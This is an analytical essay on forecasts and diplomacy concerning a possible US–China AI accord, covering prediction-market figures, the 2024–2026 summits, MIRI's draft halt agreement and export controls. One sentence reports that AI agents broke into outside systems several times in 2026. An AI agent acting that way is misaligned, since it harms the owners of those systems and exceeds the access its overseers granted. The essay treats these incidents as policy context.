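On November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to establish a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight. If governments started that day and moved as fast as the IAEA's founders did, they would approve a statute in October 2029 and it would enter into force in July 2030. Approval would come just before the deadline of the Metaculus question on an IAEA-like agency and entry into force after it, so the answer could depend on what counts as "established". WAICO took less than a year from proposal to signature, but its members did not have to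 agree on inspections.

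## Forecasts of an AI accord between the United States and China

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and experts. The participants gave a 16% chance that by 2030 the United States and China would sign a treaty requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs, though not necessarily to limit them.

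The 16% is a median, and only five or six people answered each question on average. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", so a little new information could change them a lot. Participants in the same workshop gave a 15% chance that the United States would require reports of large training runs by 2026. Joe Biden signed an executive order with such a requirement in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The participants probably underestimated how soon a government would require such reports.

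### Signing a treaty and being bound by one

Metaculus has since run two series of questions, each with several deadlines, about any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be bound by the treaty, while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both sign it. The 2025 option in the first series resolved no on January 1, 2025, so "2030" appears to mean before January 1, 2030.

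| Series and date of copy | Forecasters | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties, October 2024 | Unknown | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties, July 2025 | Unknown | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties, August 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | Unknown |
| Both sign, December 2024 | Unknown | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both sign, January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both sign, August 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

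The August forecasts come from a copy of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page, which lists both series. The copy may date from as late as mid-October 2025.

Signing should have the higher probability because it comes first and ratification can take years longer. The August forecasts imply that if both countries sign in time, there is about a 60% chance that both are also bound in time (16 divided by 26, or 25 divided by 40). That seems high if the Senate has to consent, but makes more sense if forecasters expect an executive agreement. The ratio is rough because different people answered the two series.

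The United States and the Soviet Union took the quick route in May 1988, when they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. The agreement took effect the day they signed it. A similar agreement to report large training runs could arguably satisfy both series without limiting anyone's AI.

The shorter time remaining explains most of the fall in the 2030 forecast for being a party. A 20% chance with 5.2 years left corresponds to a rate of about 0.043 a year. With 4.4 years left, the same rate gives 17%, and the forecast was 16%. The same calculation lowers the 2035 forecast from 30% to 28%, but the actual forecast was 25%. If the last copy is from October, the calculated figures are about half a point lower.

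So the Paris summit of February 2025 can explain little of the drop. In the July copy, five months later, the forecasts were still 19% and 30%, slightly above what time decay alone predicts. The rest of the drop therefore seems to have come after July. The Trump administration published an action plan that month emphasizing American dominance in AI, which may have discouraged some forecasters. But the series has only 22 forecasters, so a few old forecasts lapsing under Metaculus's withdrawal rule could have had the same effect.

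The signing forecasts fell much further. Time decay alone would have lowered them to 31% by 2030 and 56% by 2035, but the actual forecasts were 26% and 40%. Forecasters may have grown more pessimistic as they saw the new administration's policies, including its refusal to sign in Paris. Trump's election itself doesn't explain the gap, because they already knew about it in December 2024. But at least seven forecasters also joined the series. If all seven gave low probabilities, they could have lowered the median to the level of the lowest third of the original group, even if nobody in that group changed their forecast.

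### Narrower questions and very small markets

As of June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development at 9%. A treaty that only required reports of training runs would not count, because it would not limit development. But the question's title does not call for a treaty, so a joint promise by the two presidents might be enough. The deadline comes three weeks before Trump's term ends, so this is mostly a forecast of what Trump will do.

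Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had a price of 6% in March 2026 for an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027. The agreement must include a measure such as a pause, a cap on computing power or a limit on what models can do, and must state that its purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction. An AI system manages the market and wrote its rules, which accept an agreement between any two of eight major powers, such as Britain and France, although the title it then adopted requires the United States and China.

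These forecasts have different deadlines, so the table below converts each to a yearly chance, assuming a constant rate.

| Event | Date of forecast | People | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign a transparency treaty by 2030 | Spring 2023 | 5 or 6 on average | 16% | 2–3% |
| Both are parties to an AI treaty before 2030 | August 2025 | 22 | 16% | 4% |
| Both sign an AI treaty before 2030 | August 2025 | 26 | 26% | 7% |
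| Both agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% | 4% |
| Both sign restrictions on frontier research before 2027 | March 2026 | About 10 | 6% | 7% |

The agreement in the Manifold question would be much harder to reach than an AI treaty of any kind, but its forecast yearly chance is just as high. The most likely reason is that only about ten people had traded in the collection of five predictions, and few of them would bother to place a bet that lowers a chance from 6% to 2%.

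Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed 25% in April 2026, but this was only the opening price, since the market had no traders. An automated system had generated the question, and the system's own analysis, printed under the market, gave a probability of 7%.

In May 2026, Polymarket had a contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a channel or dialogue with China on AI safety by May 22. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, recorded seven traders and $72 of trading on May 13. The price of a yes share fell from 65 cents to 38 cents within about three hours. Neither price is a reliable forecast, because there was so little trading and one of the trades that set the higher price was for only $13.

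Hardly any of these questions have resolved. On an earlier Metaculus question, 11 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. The condition was met, and the treaty question resolved no. The 2025 options in both series also stood at 1% shortly before their deadline. Those forecasts were sensible, but they don't show whether 16% or 26% is right for 2030.

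### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The U.S. State Department and White House met China's foreign ministry and its economic planning agency. According to the background on the Manifold benchmark market, the two sides exchanged views on risk but made no joint technical commitment.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as a big victory for Biden after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. But Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the declaration was not a formal agreement. It also concerned the use of weapons, so even a binding version would not have controlled or monitored AI development.

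The next step came 18 months later, under a new American president. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the White House had not formally announced it, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. This comes close to the event in the Polymarket contract, which counted a dialogue as a channel but required a definitive announcement from the American side. Whether the informal remarks met that requirement was open to dispute. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that nobody signed anything in Beijing.

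When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on what it now calls "super intelligence", to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The announcement would clearly have satisfied the Polymarket contract had it come four months earlier. It did not satisfy any of the treaty questions, because a channel for reporting incidents does not monitor AI development.

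The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish basic safeguards for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That extends the Lima declaration from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* had proposed a dialogue of this kind in April 2025. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. None of the reported agreements restricts the training of AI models,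 so they do not meet the criteria of the Metaculus or Manifold questions either.

The forecasts above all date from June 2026 or earlier, so none reflects the Washington or Shenzhen summits. With no news, the 9% forecast for an agreement to limit frontier AI would have fallen to a little over 7% by early December. Whether that forecast should now be higher depends on how likely these talks are to lead to limits.

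### How talks could lead to limits

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that history is encouraging up to a point. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, almost nine years after the hotline agreement. If AI diplomacy took as long, counting from September 2026, limits would arrive in about August 2035, too late for every deadline above except the one in 2040.

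Fear of accidents is the main reason to expect faster progress. Worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that month that a warning letter from people who build frontier models should get both governments' attention. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 30% chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise.

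However, the workshop defined a moderate catastrophe loosely, as any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%. AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, and so far the two governments have responded with a dialogue and a channel. A bigger accident might have a bigger effect, but these incidents suggest that a scare does not automatically lead to limits.

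Trump and Xi have also dealt with the subject personally, at three summits in one year. Their involvement matters because Trump could conclude an executive agreement without the Senate, though the next president could withdraw from it just as easily.

An accord would not necessarily require the two countries to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would stop because it could see that the other had stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in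 training and prohibit some research. To check compliance, the coalition would track AI chips and verify how they were used.

The Institute wants a halt mainly because it believes developers are not on track to control such systems. It argues that governments could also support a halt for other reasons, including mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so Beijing and Washington could agree to one without agreeing on which danger is worst. But a government worried mainly about unemployment has milder remedies than stopping AI development, so the coalition might split over how much to give up. An agreement like the Institute's would satisfy every treaty question above if both governments signed and ratified it in time. The draft makes the technical side of such an accord easier to imagine, but it does little to raise the probability of one while neither government has taken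 it up.

### Rivalry, chips and American reluctance

The United States has been tightening its limits on chip exports to China while it talks about guardrails. BigGo Finance reports that it did so again just before the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, calls export controls the only American tool that can slow China's AI development. If the US government shares that view, it will not want to give up the controls in return for promises it cannot check.

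The United States could also trade access to AI chips for an agreement. In one of the workshop's scenarios for 2030, it proposes a ban on training runs above a certain size, and China first resists and then complies because its access to chips depends on it. The scenario assumes that China is at least five years behind the United States, but in June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead on three measures of AI capability to be about two months at the start of 2027. Access to American chips may also be less attractive to China than it was in 2023. Fudan CGAIG, a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that American conditions on chip sales have increased Chinese concerns about tampering and hidden backdoors.

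When the lead is narrow, either country could quickly fall behind if it stopped and the other cheated, so both would need very good verification. A narrow lead also gives the United States more reason to make a deal with China, because it cannot keep dangerous AI out of the world by restraining only its own companies. So far, mistrust seems to outweigh this incentive. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, finds that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, but that mistrust has also grown.

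Many people in Washington want the talks to stay as they are. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limit, because other countries could use such a limit to catch up with American companies. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. This warning against a treaty also implies that talks like these can lead to one.

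Others see more value in talks without an accord. The Carnegie Endowment argues for "AI safety in parallel". The two countries would share some information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and each would then improve its own safety work. If this succeeds, it could reduce the risk without making any of these questions more likely to resolve yes, and could even make a treaty seem less urgent.

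Trump does not seem to want new rules. After the Washington summit, he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and the U.S. trade representative said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). An accord that limited training would have to bind private American companies, so the government would need domestic rules to carry it out. In July 2026, 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance that the United States would adopt a federal AI safety law or executive order that year (Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*).

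This seems a better guide than the warm tone of the summits to whether the two countries will agree to limit frontier AI before 2029. A probability near the 7% implied by time decay still looks reasonable, though it should be lower if only a binding agreement counts. The two countries are much more likely to sign an agreement to notify each other of incidents. If they sign one, forecasters on the signing series would have to decide whether Metaculus would accept it as "monitoring".

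### A survey of foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and those of partner institutes between April 30 and June 16, 2026, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from 0, where every major country runs its own competing system, to 100, where all of them follow common rules with enforcement. The median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50.

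A respondent could choose 29 because they are certain that governments will agree on a few weak common rules, or because they see a small chance of strong rules and otherwise expect none, so the figure should not be read as a 29% chance of a treaty. The result is broadly consistent with the low Metaculus forecasts, but it cannot confirm any particular one. Of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 41% were 65 or older and 84% lived in North America, so the survey includes little of what Chinese experts think.

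Asked what would most likely lead to a binding agreement among many countries, respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China. Respondents could give this answer even if they thought a wider agreement was very unlikely. More than 70% thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, while 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it.

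If the respondents are right about the route to a strict treaty among many countries, its chances depend heavily on the chances of a US–China accord. A forecaster who gives the accord a 5% chance and a wider treaty with the same limits a 20% chance by the same date must think other countries could either go ahead without the two leading AI powers or persuade them to join.
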